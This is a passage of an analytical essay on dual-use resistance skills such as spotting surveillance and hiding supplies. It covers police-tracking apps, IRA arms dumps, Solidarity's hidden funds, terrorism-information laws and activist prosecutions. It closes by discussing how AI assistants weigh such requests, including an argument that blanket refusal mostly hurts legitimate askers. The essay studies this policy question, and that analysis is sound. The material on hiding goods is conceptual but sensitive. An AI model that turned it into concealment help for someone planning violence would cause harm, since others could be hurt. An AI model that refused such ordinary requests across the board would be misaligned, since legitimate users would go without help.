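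When not everyone in a group can learn to detect surveillance, members can share the work, which could matter a good deal in the countryside. According to a Global Witness statement published by allAfrica (2026), at least 124 land and environmental defenders were killed in 2025, more than three quarters of them small-scale farmers, Indigenous people or people of African descent. Someone who works in the fields all day can't also keep watch, but neighbours can take turns and warn each other.

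Some communities report where police officers are so that others can avoid them. This combines surveillance detection with mass messaging. Unlike a woman who checks whether someone is following her, people who post these reports on a public map share the locations with everyone who opens it, including anyone who wants to attack an officer.

#### HKmap.live

During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, volunteers used HKmap.live to report the positions of police units, along with tear gas and closed roads. The map could help residents avoid clashes and protesters avoid arrest. Some protesters were throwing petrol bombs, so the map served both peaceful and violent people in the same crowd.

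Apple removed the app in October 2019, days after approving it and shortly after a Chinese state newspaper had criticised the company. Apple said the Hong Kong police had confirmed that people were using the app to ambush officers, and that criminals were using it to find places without police. The developers replied that there was no evidence that the app had been used for ambushes. They also argued, reasonably, that the map showed the general location of groups of officers, which is much less useful for attacking a particular person than a home address.

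Some protesters attacked officers that autumn, but this doesn't show that the attackers needed the map to find them. Neither Apple nor the police published an example detailed enough for outsiders to check.

#### ICEBlock

A similar dispute began in the United States in 2025 over ICEBlock, an iPhone app for anonymously reporting sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, released it in April. It had more than 1.1 million users, according to Thubron's *Apple pulled the ICEBlock app, now its creator is suing the government*.

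Officials claimed that ICEBlock put agents' lives in danger, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). On 30 June 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, responded to the app by saying assaults on ICE officers had risen by 500%. She gave no counts, and a large percentage increase can come from a small number of assaults. The government was also making many more immigration arrests, so officers and the public had more opportunities to clash. The app had been available for only about three months and was just becoming widely known, so it is unlikely to have caused much of any increase by then.

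The most specific evidence against the app concerns a gunman who fired on an ICE office in Dallas that September, killing two immigrants and injuring a third. Thubron reports that the FBI said he had looked for tracking apps, including ICEBlock. This suggests that violent people may seek out these apps, but it doesn't show that the app helped him, because the office has a fixed location that he could have found without it. An attacker who used a reported sighting to find agents in the street would be stronger evidence.

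There is little evidence about the benefits either. There were more than a million users, so many people wanted warnings, but we can't tell from this how many reports were accurate or what people did with them. A false report could keep a family away from a clinic for no reason. People also disagree about whether helping someone avoid an immigration arrest is a benefit. Noem called it obstruction of justice, while Aaron believes he is defending people against a government that is doing wrong.

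On 2 October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had demanded the app's removal and that Apple had complied. Aaron and his company quote her in their *Amended Complaint* (2026) as proof that the government forced Apple to suppress protected speech. They are also suing over threats to prosecute Aaron, which EFF says high-ranking officials began making in June 2025. The government argues that Apple acted independently under its own guidelines.

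#### Eyes Up and local observers

Apple removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations, at about the same time. WRTV's *Federal judge rules in favor of Indiana man* reports that Apple had reviewed the app in August 2025 without objecting, and changed its position immediately after the government contacted it. In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso ordered officials to stop pressuring Apple over the app and Facebook over a group called ICE Sightings – Chicagoland. Singh's *Free speech nonprofit says US to end efforts to curb Facebook group* reports that the government accepted a permanent version of that order in November.

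La Nación's *Revés para Trump* explains that the order doesn't require Apple and Facebook to restore anything and doesn't cover other apps. The order concerns what officials may demand from a company, so it doesn't settle whether publishing sightings endangers agents. That risk probably differs between the tools. The creator of Eyes Up maintains that it doesn't show agents' locations in real time. If so, it would be more useful for preserving evidence than for finding an officer.

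Six local observers who had watched ICE raids in person in Minnesota sued the government in December 2025, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Stop Retaliating Against Minnesota Demonstrators*. In January 2026, Judge Kate Menendez temporarily barred agents from retaliating against peaceful observers. According to Common Dreams, she concluded that agents may not stop a car just because its driver is following them safely. An appeals court suspended her order later that month.

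Agents have a chance to respond if an observer they can see standing or driving nearby does something threatening, but they have no such chance with an anonymous person reading a map. However, an observer who follows too closely could cause a crash or a confrontation, unlike someone looking at a phone at home.

### What "before an attack" adds

Armed planners are probably more likely than most people to ask how to tell whether they are being followed, since the police have good reason to follow them. Suppose half of planners would ask, compared with 5% of unarmed people. The lean in requests, L, would then be 10. But with one planner for every 10,000 unarmed people, only about one asker in 1,000 would be a planner. Refusing everyone who asks would mostly hurt people with violent former partners, dangerous jobs or needless fears.

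The result changes if the person mentions preparing an attack. This comparison assumes that 5% of planners are careless enough to say so, and uses two guesses for how many unarmed people would say the same.

| Invented numbers | One unarmed person in a million says so | One unarmed person in 10,000 says so |
|---|---|---|
| L | 50,000 | 500 |
| Planners for each unarmed asker | 5 | 0.05 |

With the lower guess, most people who ask this way are planners. With the higher one, which might be more realistic if many novelists use the assistant, there are 20 unarmed askers for every planner, but the lean toward planners is still 50 times as large as for the general question. The novelist also loses little if the assistant helps with the scene but leaves out advice that would work in practice.

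Surveillance detection therefore helps armed groups only moderately more than unarmed ones in general, but much more when the person asking connects it to violence they are planning. Most people planning violence won't mention that connection, so an assistant that looks for it will mainly catch the careless ones. For the others, the assistant has to rely on the fact that a general answer helps little against a trained police team.

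The assistant also has to work out who is planning the attack. Protection International wrote its booklet for people who fear that someone is watching them before an attack, and a defender could easily describe her own situation in those words. An assistant that refused every request containing those words would refuse her as well as the bomber.

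## Supply caching

A hidden store protects both the person and the supplies, and lets the group resume its work after a raid. A woman who realises that the police are following her can stop going to meetings, but she may still have 500 banned leaflets in her flat. If a friend has hidden them elsewhere, the police will find nothing in the flat to convict her with. Even if they arrest her, the leaflets survive, and other people can hand them out later.

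How much the store is worth depends on how hard the goods are to replace:

time saved = (chance of losing goods kept at home − chance of losing hidden goods) × time needed to replace them

Suppose a group has a 50% chance of losing goods that its members keep at home and a 10% chance of losing hidden ones.

| Invented numbers | Time to replace | Average time saved by hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, if shops sell it freely | 1 week | 0.4 weeks |
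| A duplicating machine, if the state controls who has one | 26 weeks | 10.4 weeks |
| Smuggled weapons | 260 weeks | 104 weeks |

Most open campaigns are near the top of the table. They mainly need marchers, who can't be stockpiled, and banners, which volunteers can repaint within days. An armed cell often depends on supplies that it can't buy openly and that people would be imprisoned for possessing.

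### The IRA's arms dumps

Much of the Provisional IRA's arsenal dated from when Libya was supplying the group, about twenty years before it disarmed in 2005. John de Chastelain, the Canadian general who led the independent commission overseeing the disarmament, guessed that replacing the weapons would take "a hell of a long time", according to CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005). But he said that most of the group's activity in the previous ten years had not needed such a large arsenal, so the arms dumps mattered more for some kinds of violence than for others.

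The dumps also made peace easier to reverse. The IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994, broke it in February 1996 and restored it in July 1997, and kept its weapons throughout. Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, therefore had good reason to demand disarmament as well as a ceasefire.

The IRA put its weapons beyond use in stages between 2001 and September 2005. The Arms Control Association's *IRA Disarms After 36 Years* (2005) reports that the commissioners then announced that they believed these arms were "the totality of the IRA arsenal". De Chastelain, their chairman, conceded to journalists that he could not know this for certain. The commission relied on the IRA's word, its own observations and estimates from the security forces, which gave only a range for each type of weapon. In January 2006 the commission reported on allegations that the IRA had kept some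 weapons.

The IRA may not have known exactly what it had either. De Chastelain had heard that its members spent more than a month searching the country for weapons, and much of the ammunition came in loose, apparently from many people and places. Some weapons had gone to breakaway groups. Others may have been lost because the person responsible for them had died without telling anyone where they were. A full inventory would have prevented some of these losses, but it would have been disastrous if the police had found it. Shapiro describes the same trade-off between control and security in how secret groups handle money.

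Weapons can outlast the people who hide them and the reasons for hiding them. De Chastelain recognised a Bren machine gun, a type he remembered from Britain in the 1950s, among the weapons the IRA gave up.

### Solidarity's 80 million złoty

Solidarity was an independent Polish trade union with about 10 million members in 1981. On 3 December that year, ten days before the government imposed martial law, activists in Wrocław withdrew 80 million złoty from its regional bank account. This was about a thousand years' pay at the average wage of 6,000 to 7,000 złoty a month. They gave the money to the archbishop of Wrocław for safekeeping. Wełyczko (2010), in *Skarb Solidarności* ("Solidarity's Treasure"), explains that the activists could see a crackdown coming but didn't know the date.

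The money belonged to the union, which had authorised its treasurer, Józef Pinior, to withdraw it. After the government banned Solidarity in 1982, it claimed the union's property, so keeping the money from the state became illegal. In 1985 the government gave the official trade unions $4.8 million that it had seized from Solidarity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Solidarity Funds Shifted* (1985). The Wrocław money would probably have gone to those unions too if the activists had left it in the bank.

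Instead, they used it to support the underground union and to help victims of government persecution and their families. They spent about 32 million złoty between 1982 and 1989. The archbishop had the savings changed into dollars, and the union got $55,000 back in 1990. If the savings had stayed in złoty, inflation would have reduced the unspent 48 million to the equivalent of 4,800 new złoty by 1995.

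The activists faced the same record-keeping problem as the IRA. The archbishop wanted to give them a receipt, and asked what would happen if he suddenly died. Pinior refused the receipt because they would have had to hide it as carefully as the money. The archbishop lived, so the lack of a receipt did no harm. However, the underground union did keep detailed records of its spending. Its cashier was the scholar Kazimierz Jerie, who with his wife preserved a large archive of receipts. These helped Pinior account for the money at a regional congress in March 1990.

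The records mattered because government media had spread the story that the activists had stolen the money. Two decades after the union got its dollars back, Wełyczko wrote that hundreds of people still believed this. Secrecy hurt Solidarity in a way that it might not have hurt an armed cell, because a union depends on its members' trust, while a cell can survive a bad reputation among strangers.

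The people involved were punished too. The bank director who kept quiet about the withdrawal lost his post. Pinior was sentenced to four years in prison for his underground work, and in 1985 a bailiff seized everything he owned because he hadn't handed the 80 million to the state.

Wrocław was an unusual success. Other regions withdrew smaller sums, and Wełyczko credits only the Wrocław group with both saving the union's cash and accounting for it afterwards. His account is openly admiring, and nobody knows how many strikes or leaflets the money paid for. Solidarity also survived underground in cities without such a fund, partly with help from abroad.

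Underground publishers in Poland also hid duplicating machines, ink and paper. The state controlled access to printing equipment, so a machine lost in a police raid was hard to replace, and possessing one could lead to prison. In 1982, a duplicator there was scarce and incriminating in much the same way as a rifle was in Belfast. Some governments fear leaflets nearly as much as guns, so a group's need for hidden stores depends on how its government treats the goods.

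### Supplies that people store openly

In a democracy, a union can usually keep its strike fund in a bank, but it may try to put the money out of reach when it expects a court to seize it. The National Union of Mineworkers moved money abroad for this reason during the British miners' strike of 1984–85, and court-appointed accountants traced much of it.

Most people who store supplies have no opponent to hide them from. In its *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), the European Commission promised guidelines to help the population become self-sufficient for at least 72 hours in a crisis, including advice on storing essential supplies. The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025) reports that plans in Germany and the Nordic countries partly inspired the strategy. Bayer's *EU tells the public to hold 72 hours of emergency supplies* (2025) reports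 that Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner responsible, posted a video of useful items, including food, water, a radio, medication and cash.

These households ask questions similar to those of people who cache supplies, such as what to store and how long it will last, though they aren't strictly caching because they don't need to keep their supplies secret. In surveys the Commission cites, 65% of Europeans said in 2024 that they needed more information to prepare for disasters or emergencies. Even if every armed planner in Europe asked about storing food, they would be a tiny share of the people asking.

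### Whether the hiding or the goods matter more

The cases differ both in what people stored and in whether they hid it.

| | Stored openly | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Food, money or printing equipment** | Household emergency supplies | Solidarity's 80 million złoty and the underground presses |
| **Weapons** | An army's armoury | The IRA's arms dumps |

Hiding something suggests that its owner fears an opponent, which could be a dictatorship, a burglar or a violent husband. A woman who plans to leave a violent husband may need to hide cash and her passport for weeks. Caching, like hiding reconnaissance, helps secret groups most, whether or not they are violent.

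The lean of supply caching seems to depend mainly on what people hide. Few peaceful people want to hide weapons, so the lean in requests, L, should be far higher for a question about hiding rifles than for one about hiding savings. Hidden rifles can also do more harm, since a forgotten rifle can still kill someone twenty years later, while forgotten banknotes mostly lose their value.

An assistant can't see the goods, however. Someone hiding a pistol can say it is a necklace, and advice on hiding small valuables might serve him almost as well. Distinguishing by goods works better when the advice depends on them. For example, advice on keeping weapons in working order is useless to someone hiding banknotes. General advice on hiding things is harder to classify because it helps both Solidarity's treasurer and an IRA quartermaster.

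### Resistance planning in the Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are a hard test case because their governments want citizens to be ready for both armed and unarmed resistance if Russia invades. LETA's *Lithuanian MPs OK civil resistance training strategy* (2022) reports that 114 members of Lithuania's parliament voted for a strategy to prepare the population, with one abstention and no recorded opposition. The defence minister, Arvydas Anušauskas, said the preparations would include practical skills in both kinds of resistance, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *Seimas approves civil resistance readiness strategy*.

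Food can sustain armed fighters as well as civilians, as the region's history shows. After the Soviet Union reoccupied the Baltic states in 1944, armed partisans known as the Forest Brothers fought it from the woods, and they needed food as much as ammunition to keep fighting. *Civilian-Based Resistance in the Baltic States* (Binnendijk and Kepe, 2021) describes how mass deportations and forced collectivization gradually destroyed the network of farms that supported them. The partisans' decline suggests that stores are a poor substitute for supporters who can keep supplying a group.

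People disagree about whether feeding the Forest Brothers did harm. The Soviet authorities treated them as bandits, while many people in the Baltic states honour them as patriots. Someone who considers a particular armed struggle just would reject the decision rule's assumption that helping an armed group is harmful on average.

Current planning keeps weapons and civilian supplies fairly separate. When Binnendijk and Kepe wrote, all three countries restricted civilians' access to arms in peacetime, and Lithuania's National Defence Volunteer Forces kept their weapons in company or battalion stores. A 2016 change let members of the Lithuanian Riflemen's Union, another volunteer organisation, keep certain privately bought firearms at home. Binnendijk and Kepe recommend a clear division between civilian and military roles, partly to protect civilians. They suggest civilians could hinder an invader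 without weapons by denying its troops local food, water and medical supplies.

Officials have already stored some civilian supplies openly. Lithuania has begun stocking folding beds and hygiene products for people who might have to leave their homes, and the city of Kaunas is preparing to shelter up to 300,000 people, according to Mediafax's *Statele baltice pregătesc evacuarea a peste un milion de oameni*. Latvia runs a household campaign called "72 Hours" and teaches nonviolent civil resistance in schools, according to the Atlantic Council's *The evolution of Latvia's defense and security policy in resilience building*.

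Plans for unarmed resistance are less advanced. Lithuania planned to spend €114.2 million between 2023 and 2025 on preparing citizens for civil resistance. But the National Audit Office of Lithuania found in *Preparation of Citizens of the Republic of Lithuania for Civil Resistance* (2025) that the organisation of unarmed resistance was still at the planning stage. The council meant to advise on the work first met in May 2025, almost 17 months after the government created it. Under a draft plan, the Riflemen's Union would coordinate unarmed citizens and organise their support for the army, so the unarmed part of the plan would also help soldiers fight.

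Governments have hidden supplies for armed resistance. According to Fiala and Pettersson's *ROC(K) Solid Preparedness*, several NATO countries maintained secret "stay-behind" networks during the Cold War to carry out sabotage and guerrilla attacks after a Soviet invasion. In the 1950s, the United States hid weapons in neutral Austria for defensive reasons and left them there for decades, telling the Austrian government about them only in 1996.

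In peacetime, the distinction between goods works well in the Baltic states. A teacher in Vilnius who wants to store three days of food has nothing to hide, and a volunteer with a question about his rifle can ask his commander. Neither needs an AI assistant to explain how to hide weapons. Under an occupation, the commander might be dead or in prison, and soldiers might punish the teacher for keeping food from them. Both would have reason to hide their supplies, and it would be much harder to tell from their questions which of them meant to fight.

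## How the law sorts such knowledge

A judge who has to tell the teacher in Vilnius from the volunteer with a rifle has far more to go on than an AI assistant does. Police can search both homes, witnesses can testify, and lawyers can spend weeks arguing over one person's intentions. Courts still make mistakes, and which ones they make depends a good deal on what the law requires them to consider.

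Legislators have mostly restricted such knowledge by content, recipient or purpose. A law based on content can forbid people to keep material that would help a terrorist. One based on the recipient can forbid anyone to train certain groups. One based on purpose punishes a teacher only if she intends or knows that someone will use the lesson for violence.

### Information that would help a terrorist

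Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone preparing or committing terrorism, which, taken literally, includes a street map.

The defendant in the Court of Appeal's *K v R* (2008), usually known as *R v K*, had an al-Qaeda training manual and two other texts, one on organising jihadist movements and one arguing that Muslims must work for an Islamic state. When the judges asked what section 58 covered, the prosecutor said it would cover even an A to Z, the standard London street atlas, if the owner meant to give it to a terrorist. The judges rejected this and held that section 58 covers a document only if it is likely to give a terrorist "practical assistance", which excludes propaganda that merely encourages terrorism. The information must also be suspicious in itself,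 so prosecutors can't use other evidence about the owner to make possessing an innocent document a crime.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a similar view of everyday information in R v G and R v J (2009). It reasoned that Parliament can't have meant to punish people for having information the public regularly uses, just because a terrorist could use it too. This resembles the reasoning behind lean, since peaceful people want street maps too.

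The Lords were much stricter about excuses. The Court of Appeal's *G v R* (2008) describes a prisoner, G, who had collected bomb-making plans and drawn maps of a Territorial Army centre, marking the armoury. He said he had wanted to "wind up" the prison staff. A psychiatrist diagnosed untreated paranoid schizophrenia and thought G had probably imagined the officers whispering about him. The court followed *R v K* and ruled that G could offer his explanation as a reasonable excuse, since it didn't involve terrorism.

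The Lords reversed that decision. According to Mental Health Law Online's case report on *R v G; R v J*, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew he had the material and what kind of information it contained, but not that he had a terrorist purpose. The excuse must be objectively reasonable, and neither annoying prison officers nor being mentally ill qualified.

A jury can therefore convict someone under section 58 who never planned to hurt anyone. Even people with good excuses may be held in custody while they explain them. In May 2008, police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham, over an al-Qaeda manual he had downloaded from a US government website for his research. They held him for nearly a week, released him without charge and later paid him £20,000. In 2017 a jury acquitted Josh Walker, who had fought the Islamic State alongside a Kurdish militia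 and had kept part of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which includes bomb-making instructions. He said he had printed it for a student role-playing game.

Parliament amended section 58 in 2019 to expressly include journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses, but the offence now also covers viewing the information online without saving it.

An information test also misses a planner who prepares with only a street atlas. Britain has other offences for such people, such as section 57 of the same Act, which covers possessing any article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose.

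#### No exception for resisting a tyrant

In R v F (2007), a Libyan refugee was charged under section 58 of the Terrorism Act. Prosecutors said he had documents about explosives and about setting up a secret cell to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. His lawyers argued that the Act shouldn't protect a dictatorship, and that opposing one was a reasonable excuse for having the documents.

The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. The Act's definition of terrorism covers violence meant to influence the government of any country. The Act has no list of governments that people may violently resist, and the judges declined to add one. Juries therefore don't have to decide which foreign rebels deserve to win, but British law also doesn't make a distinction that many people consider essential. Four years later, British aircraft were bombing Gaddafi's forces while Libyan rebels fought to overthrow him.

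R v F doesn't affect most civil resistance. A guide to organising a strike against Gaddafi, for example, wouldn't help anyone commit terrorism. The distinction between civil resistance and terrorism is less clear for activists who damage property, as the dispute over the Palestine Action ban shows.

### Peaceful skills for listed groups

Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010) concerned information that nobody claimed was dangerous. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organisation, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to settle disputes through international law and petition the United Nations. The PKK had fought the Turkish state since 1984, and the US government had listed it as a foreign terrorist organisation. Federal law prohibits giving such groups "material support", which includes training and expert advice.

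The law defines training as teaching "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice as advice based on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the planned lessons met these definitions, and that Congress could ban them without violating the right to free speech. The teacher has to know that the group is listed or engages in terrorism, but doesn't have to intend to help it commit terrorism. Americans can still praise the PKK or campaign for Kurdish rights, as long as they don't coordinate with the group.

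The distinction between specialised and general knowledge is a rough measure of uplift. A lecture on Kurdish history adds little to what fighters can do, while a course on petitioning the UN gives them a new ability. However, the distinction doesn't separate peaceful abilities from violent ones. Practical instruction in any of the five skills would probably count as training, including a lesson on preserving evidence of a massacre for a court.

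Chief Justice John Roberts argued that even peaceful lessons could be banned because they could free a group's resources for violence, make it look more legitimate, and harm relations with allies such as Turkey. He added that the PKK might use negotiations to buy time before its next attack. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, writing that the government had shown no good evidence that such lessons would help terrorism. He would have required proof that the teacher knew or intended that they would.

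Breyer seems right about freed resources. A group that receives food can spend its food budget on rifles, but a group that wouldn't otherwise have paid for law classes saves no money by getting them free. Roberts's concern about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because a group can benefit from being seen with respectable lawyers whatever they teach.

The ban mainly harms efforts to end wars. In May 2025 the PKK announced that it would disband and stop fighting. A group making that change badly needs advice on law and negotiation, but the ban stops people from giving it because it is based on who receives the advice. The ban also doesn't stop anyone from teaching a newly formed cell, since the cell isn't on any list.

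### Instruction with a violent purpose

A 1999 US law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person while knowing that he intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A chemistry teacher who explains why some compounds explode commits no offence, even if a pupil later builds a bomb, unless she knew or intended that he would.

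Intent is hard to prove, but a defendant who thinks prosecutors can prove it may plead guilty instead of risking a trial. Sherman Austin, an anarchist in California, ran a website that hosted a protest guide, written by someone else, with crude bomb-making instructions. He pleaded guilty under section 842(p) and received a year in prison in 2003. He later said he had feared a much longer sentence if he lost at trial. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether he had wanted anyone to bomb anything or had only been careless about what his site contained.

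The purpose test also favours teachers who avoid finding out what their students want. Someone who publishes instructions publicly may know that a few readers are violent without knowing which ones, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that he intended to help them.

The three laws give quite different answers in the following cases, even ignoring that one is British and two are American.

| Who learns what | Section 58 | The ban in Holder | Section 842(p) |
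|---|---|---|---|
| A curious student keeps bomb-making notes | Covered, unless she has a reasonable excuse | Not covered | Not covered |
| A listed group learns to petition the UN | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An unlisted cell learns to make a bomb from someone who knows its plans | Covered, if it keeps notes | Not covered | Covered |
| An unlisted cell learns to notice police followers from someone who knows its plans | Depends on the notes | Not covered | Not covered, because no explosives or similar weapons are involved |

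Section 842(p) gives an acceptable result for the case in the third row, since few people would object to punishing that teacher, but it doesn't cover the five resistance skills. A broader American statute covers much of what it leaves out by banning material support for particular violent crimes, whoever commits them. The teacher in the last row could be guilty under that statute if she knew her lesson would help with such a crime.

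### How governments use these laws against unarmed people

All these tests depend on prosecutors and judges honestly looking for violence. A government that fears its critics can treat their precautions as evidence of a plot.

In April 2014, Ethiopian police arrested three journalists and six members of Zone 9, a group of bloggers who wrote about politics and human rights. Prosecutors charged them under the country's 2009 anti-terrorism law. The accusations included taking training in digital security with *Security in-a-Box*, a guide that Front Line Defenders had helped to produce for people in their position.

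The government dropped the charges against five of the nine in July 2015, shortly before President Barack Obama visited. In October a court cleared the others of terrorism but ordered one, Befekadu Hailu, to face a lesser charge of inciting violence. By then they had spent almost 18 months in jail for behaviour that is common among journalists in repressive countries.

In July 2017, Turkish police raided a workshop on Büyükada, an island near Istanbul, that covered digital security and coping with stress. They detained two foreign trainers and eight Turkish human rights defenders, including İdil Eser, the director of Amnesty International Turkey. Prosecutors used the discussion of protecting data as evidence of links to terrorism, and eight of the ten stayed in jail until October. Taner Kılıç, Amnesty's chair in Turkey, became a defendant in the same case although he had not attended the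 workshop.

In July 2020 a court acquitted seven of the eleven defendants, including both trainers. It convicted Kılıç of belonging to a terrorist organisation and Eser and two others of assisting one. An appeal court overturned these convictions in 2022, and a court acquitted all four in June 2023, almost six years after the raid.

The case against Kılıç relied on the claim that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The government said the app belonged to the movement it blamed for a failed coup in 2016. Kılıç denied using it, and a police examination found no trace of it on his phone. In December 2017 the authorities admitted that more than 11,000 phone users had connected to ByLock's servers unintentionally because other software redirected them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (2023) that Turkish courts had treated using ByLock as almost automatic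 proof of membership in an armed terrorist organisation.

An app that hardly anyone outside a banned movement used could in principle have a very high lean. But the Turkish authorities still had to identify its users correctly and show that those users knew about and wanted violence. Acquittals came too late to prevent much of the harm in these cases. The Zone 9 bloggers couldn't publish from prison, and other activists learned that attending a security workshop could lead to arrest.

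### The Prairieland trial

Prosecutors in Texas, unlike those in Ethiopia and Turkey, had an attack to explain. On the night of 4 July 2025, about a dozen people gathered outside Prairieland Detention Center, which holds immigrants for ICE. They set off fireworks, and some of them damaged vehicles and a guard hut. When a police officer arrived, someone shot him in the neck, but he survived.

On 13 March 2026 a federal jury convicted Benjamin Song of attempting to murder the officer. It also convicted Song and seven others of rioting, using explosives (the fireworks) and providing material support to terrorists. The ninth defendant, Daniel Sanchez Estrada, had not been there, and the jury convicted him of concealing documents.

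President Donald Trump had signed an order in September 2025 designating antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, as a domestic terrorist organisation, but the charges didn't depend on it. As Osibamowo (2026) explains in *The DOJ says it won its first terrorism trial against antifa*, prosecutors had to show that the defendants had helped people who committed certain federal crimes, in this case destroying government property and attempting to murder a federal officer. The jury instructions ran to dozens of pages and mentioned antifa once. Judge Mark Pittman, a Trump appointee, asked a prosecutor why it mattered whether the group was antifa or a Methodist women's society.

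#### Two accounts of the same night

The prosecution described a planned ambush. According to the Justice Department's *Antifa Cell Members Convicted in Prairieland ICE Detention Center Shooting* (2026), the group brought eleven firearms and body armour, and some members had attended a peaceful protest at the site that day and then reported on its security. A defendant who had pleaded guilty testified that Song had proposed freeing the detainees and told the others to bring rifles. On a police recording, Song shouts "get to the rifles!" before the shooting.

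The defence described a noisy protest that one man had ruined, with fireworks meant to show the detainees they had support outside. The Intercept (2026) reported that Sanchez Estrada's lawyer told the jury the case should have been a three-day trial of one person for attempted murder. Song's lawyer said his client had fired at the ground to distract the officer, and that a bullet might have ricocheted. The defence called no witnesses, but several prosecution witnesses helped its case. The Texas Observer's *How the Prairieland 'Antifa' Verdict Threatens the Anti-Trump Resistance* reports that they said the violence had surprised them and denied that they or the defendants belonged to an antifa group.

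The jury didn't fully accept either account. Prosecutors had also charged four of the others with attempted murder, arguing that they could reasonably have foreseen that Song would shoot, according to Courthouse News' *Jury hears closing arguments in ICE facility shooting trial* (2026). The jurors acquitted all four of that charge. They also acquitted Song on two of his three attempted murder counts, according to CBS News' *Jury finds defendants guilty of terrorism-related charges*. They could still convict the others of material support, because destroying government property was enough for that charge.

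#### Signal messages as evidence

Prosecutors used the defendants' secure messaging in two ways. The much more convincing one relied on the contents of the messages, which were relevant in the ordinary sense. In the chats shown to the jury, members discussed reconnaissance and whether to bring guns. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that in one message Song told another defendant, Zachary Evetts, that he expected a "confrontation".

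Prosecutors also treated the group's use of Signal, an encrypted app, as suspicious. They pointed out that its members used nicknames and set messages to delete automatically. In his closing argument, prosecutor Shawn Smith called using Signal and wearing black clothes "tactics that assisted in the ambush of a cop". The government's expert on antifa admitted that he used Signal too.

We can also apply the formula for lean to using the app. If half of peaceful organisers use encrypted messaging, L can't exceed 2, even if every armed planner uses it. Jurors should therefore infer very little from the fact that someone had Signal. Deleting messages might be somewhat more informative, but a reporter protecting her sources does that too.

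American prosecutors have also made this argument against right-wing defendants. In the first federal trial over a plot to kidnap Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a prosecutor told jurors to remember one word, "OpSec" (operational security), and cited the group's encrypted messages, according to Michigan Public (2022). The jury acquitted two of the four men and couldn't agree on the other two, whom a second jury later convicted.

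Prosecutors in the two states drew opposite conclusions from first aid. At a related Michigan trial, a prosecutor cited militia members' failure to store food or teach first aid as evidence that they were preparing for war, Michigan Public reported. At Prairieland, prosecutors cited the group's first-aid kits as evidence of an ambush. Both arguments may be fair, since tourniquets packed with rifles suggest a different purpose from a class on treating burns.

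#### Pamphlets and a cardboard box

Some of the defendants belonged to a reading group and printed zines, which are small homemade magazines. Prosecutors showed jurors radical zines, internet memes and drawings of burning police cars. The prosecutors accepted that the US Constitution protected this material, but said it showed that the defendants were steeped in antifa tactics. The material may have helped to explain a motive, but it was poor evidence that a particular reader knew what Song would do, because many people read about revolution without shooting anyone.

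The zines mattered most for Sanchez Estrada. His wife, Maricela Rueda, was one of the protesters. After her arrest, she told him by phone from jail to "move whatever you need to move at the house", according to Reason's *Prairieland Verdict* (2026). Officers then watched him take a box of zines and other political papers to another home.

Prosecutors argued that he was helping to cover up the attack by keeping evidence from investigators. If so, it didn't matter that the papers were legal to own, because hiding even an ordinary diary for that purpose can be a crime. His lawyer replied that the papers were his own, that the timing showed he hadn't acted on his wife's instructions, and that an agent had testified that investigators had used none of them. The jury evidently believed the prosecution about his purpose.

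Sanchez Estrada's sentence is harder to defend. *Prairieland Defendant Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison for Moving a Box* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Judge Reed O'Connor gave him 30 years on 23 June 2026, applying guidelines that increase sentences for crimes linked to terrorism. Song received 100 years. Nathan Baumann received 22 months; he had been at Prairieland that night, but later pleaded guilty and testified for the government (Support the Prairieland Defendants, *Transcript of the Federal Trial & Sentencing*, 2026). Judges often reward cooperation, but a gap of more than 28 years is still very large when nobody accused Sanchez Estrada of taking part in the attack. He was among at least four defendants who had given notice of an appeal by the end of June (Osibamowo, *At least 4 Prairieland ICE shooting defendants to appeal convictions*, 2026).

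## How AI assistants treat these skills now

AI companies also have to decide who may learn what, and their rules affect far more people than any court's rulings do. A model applies the rules within seconds, usually without anyone at the company reading the question.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Neither document treats the five skills as a group, but some of the rules apply to these skills.

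### Anthropic's costs and benefits

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic wants Claude to weigh a request that might lead to harm. Claude should consider how likely the harm is, given the plausible reasons for asking, and how much difference its answer would make, which is less if the information is freely available. It should also consider how severe the harm would be and how many people it would affect. These factors are close to the base rate, uplift and damage in the decision rule.

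Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, then choose the best response to all of them. In their example, people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or worried about safety, and the few who mean harm would gain little from the answer, so Claude can probably say which chemicals to keep apart and why. It should be more hesitant if someone asks for step-by-step instructions to make the gas.

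Most questions about noticing a follower would probably pass this exercise, but it depends on a guess about how many of the 1,000 people asking are planning an attack. The guess matters less when the harm is extreme. Askell and colleagues would have Claude decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to do harm, and help with others even if most of the people asking had bad intentions.

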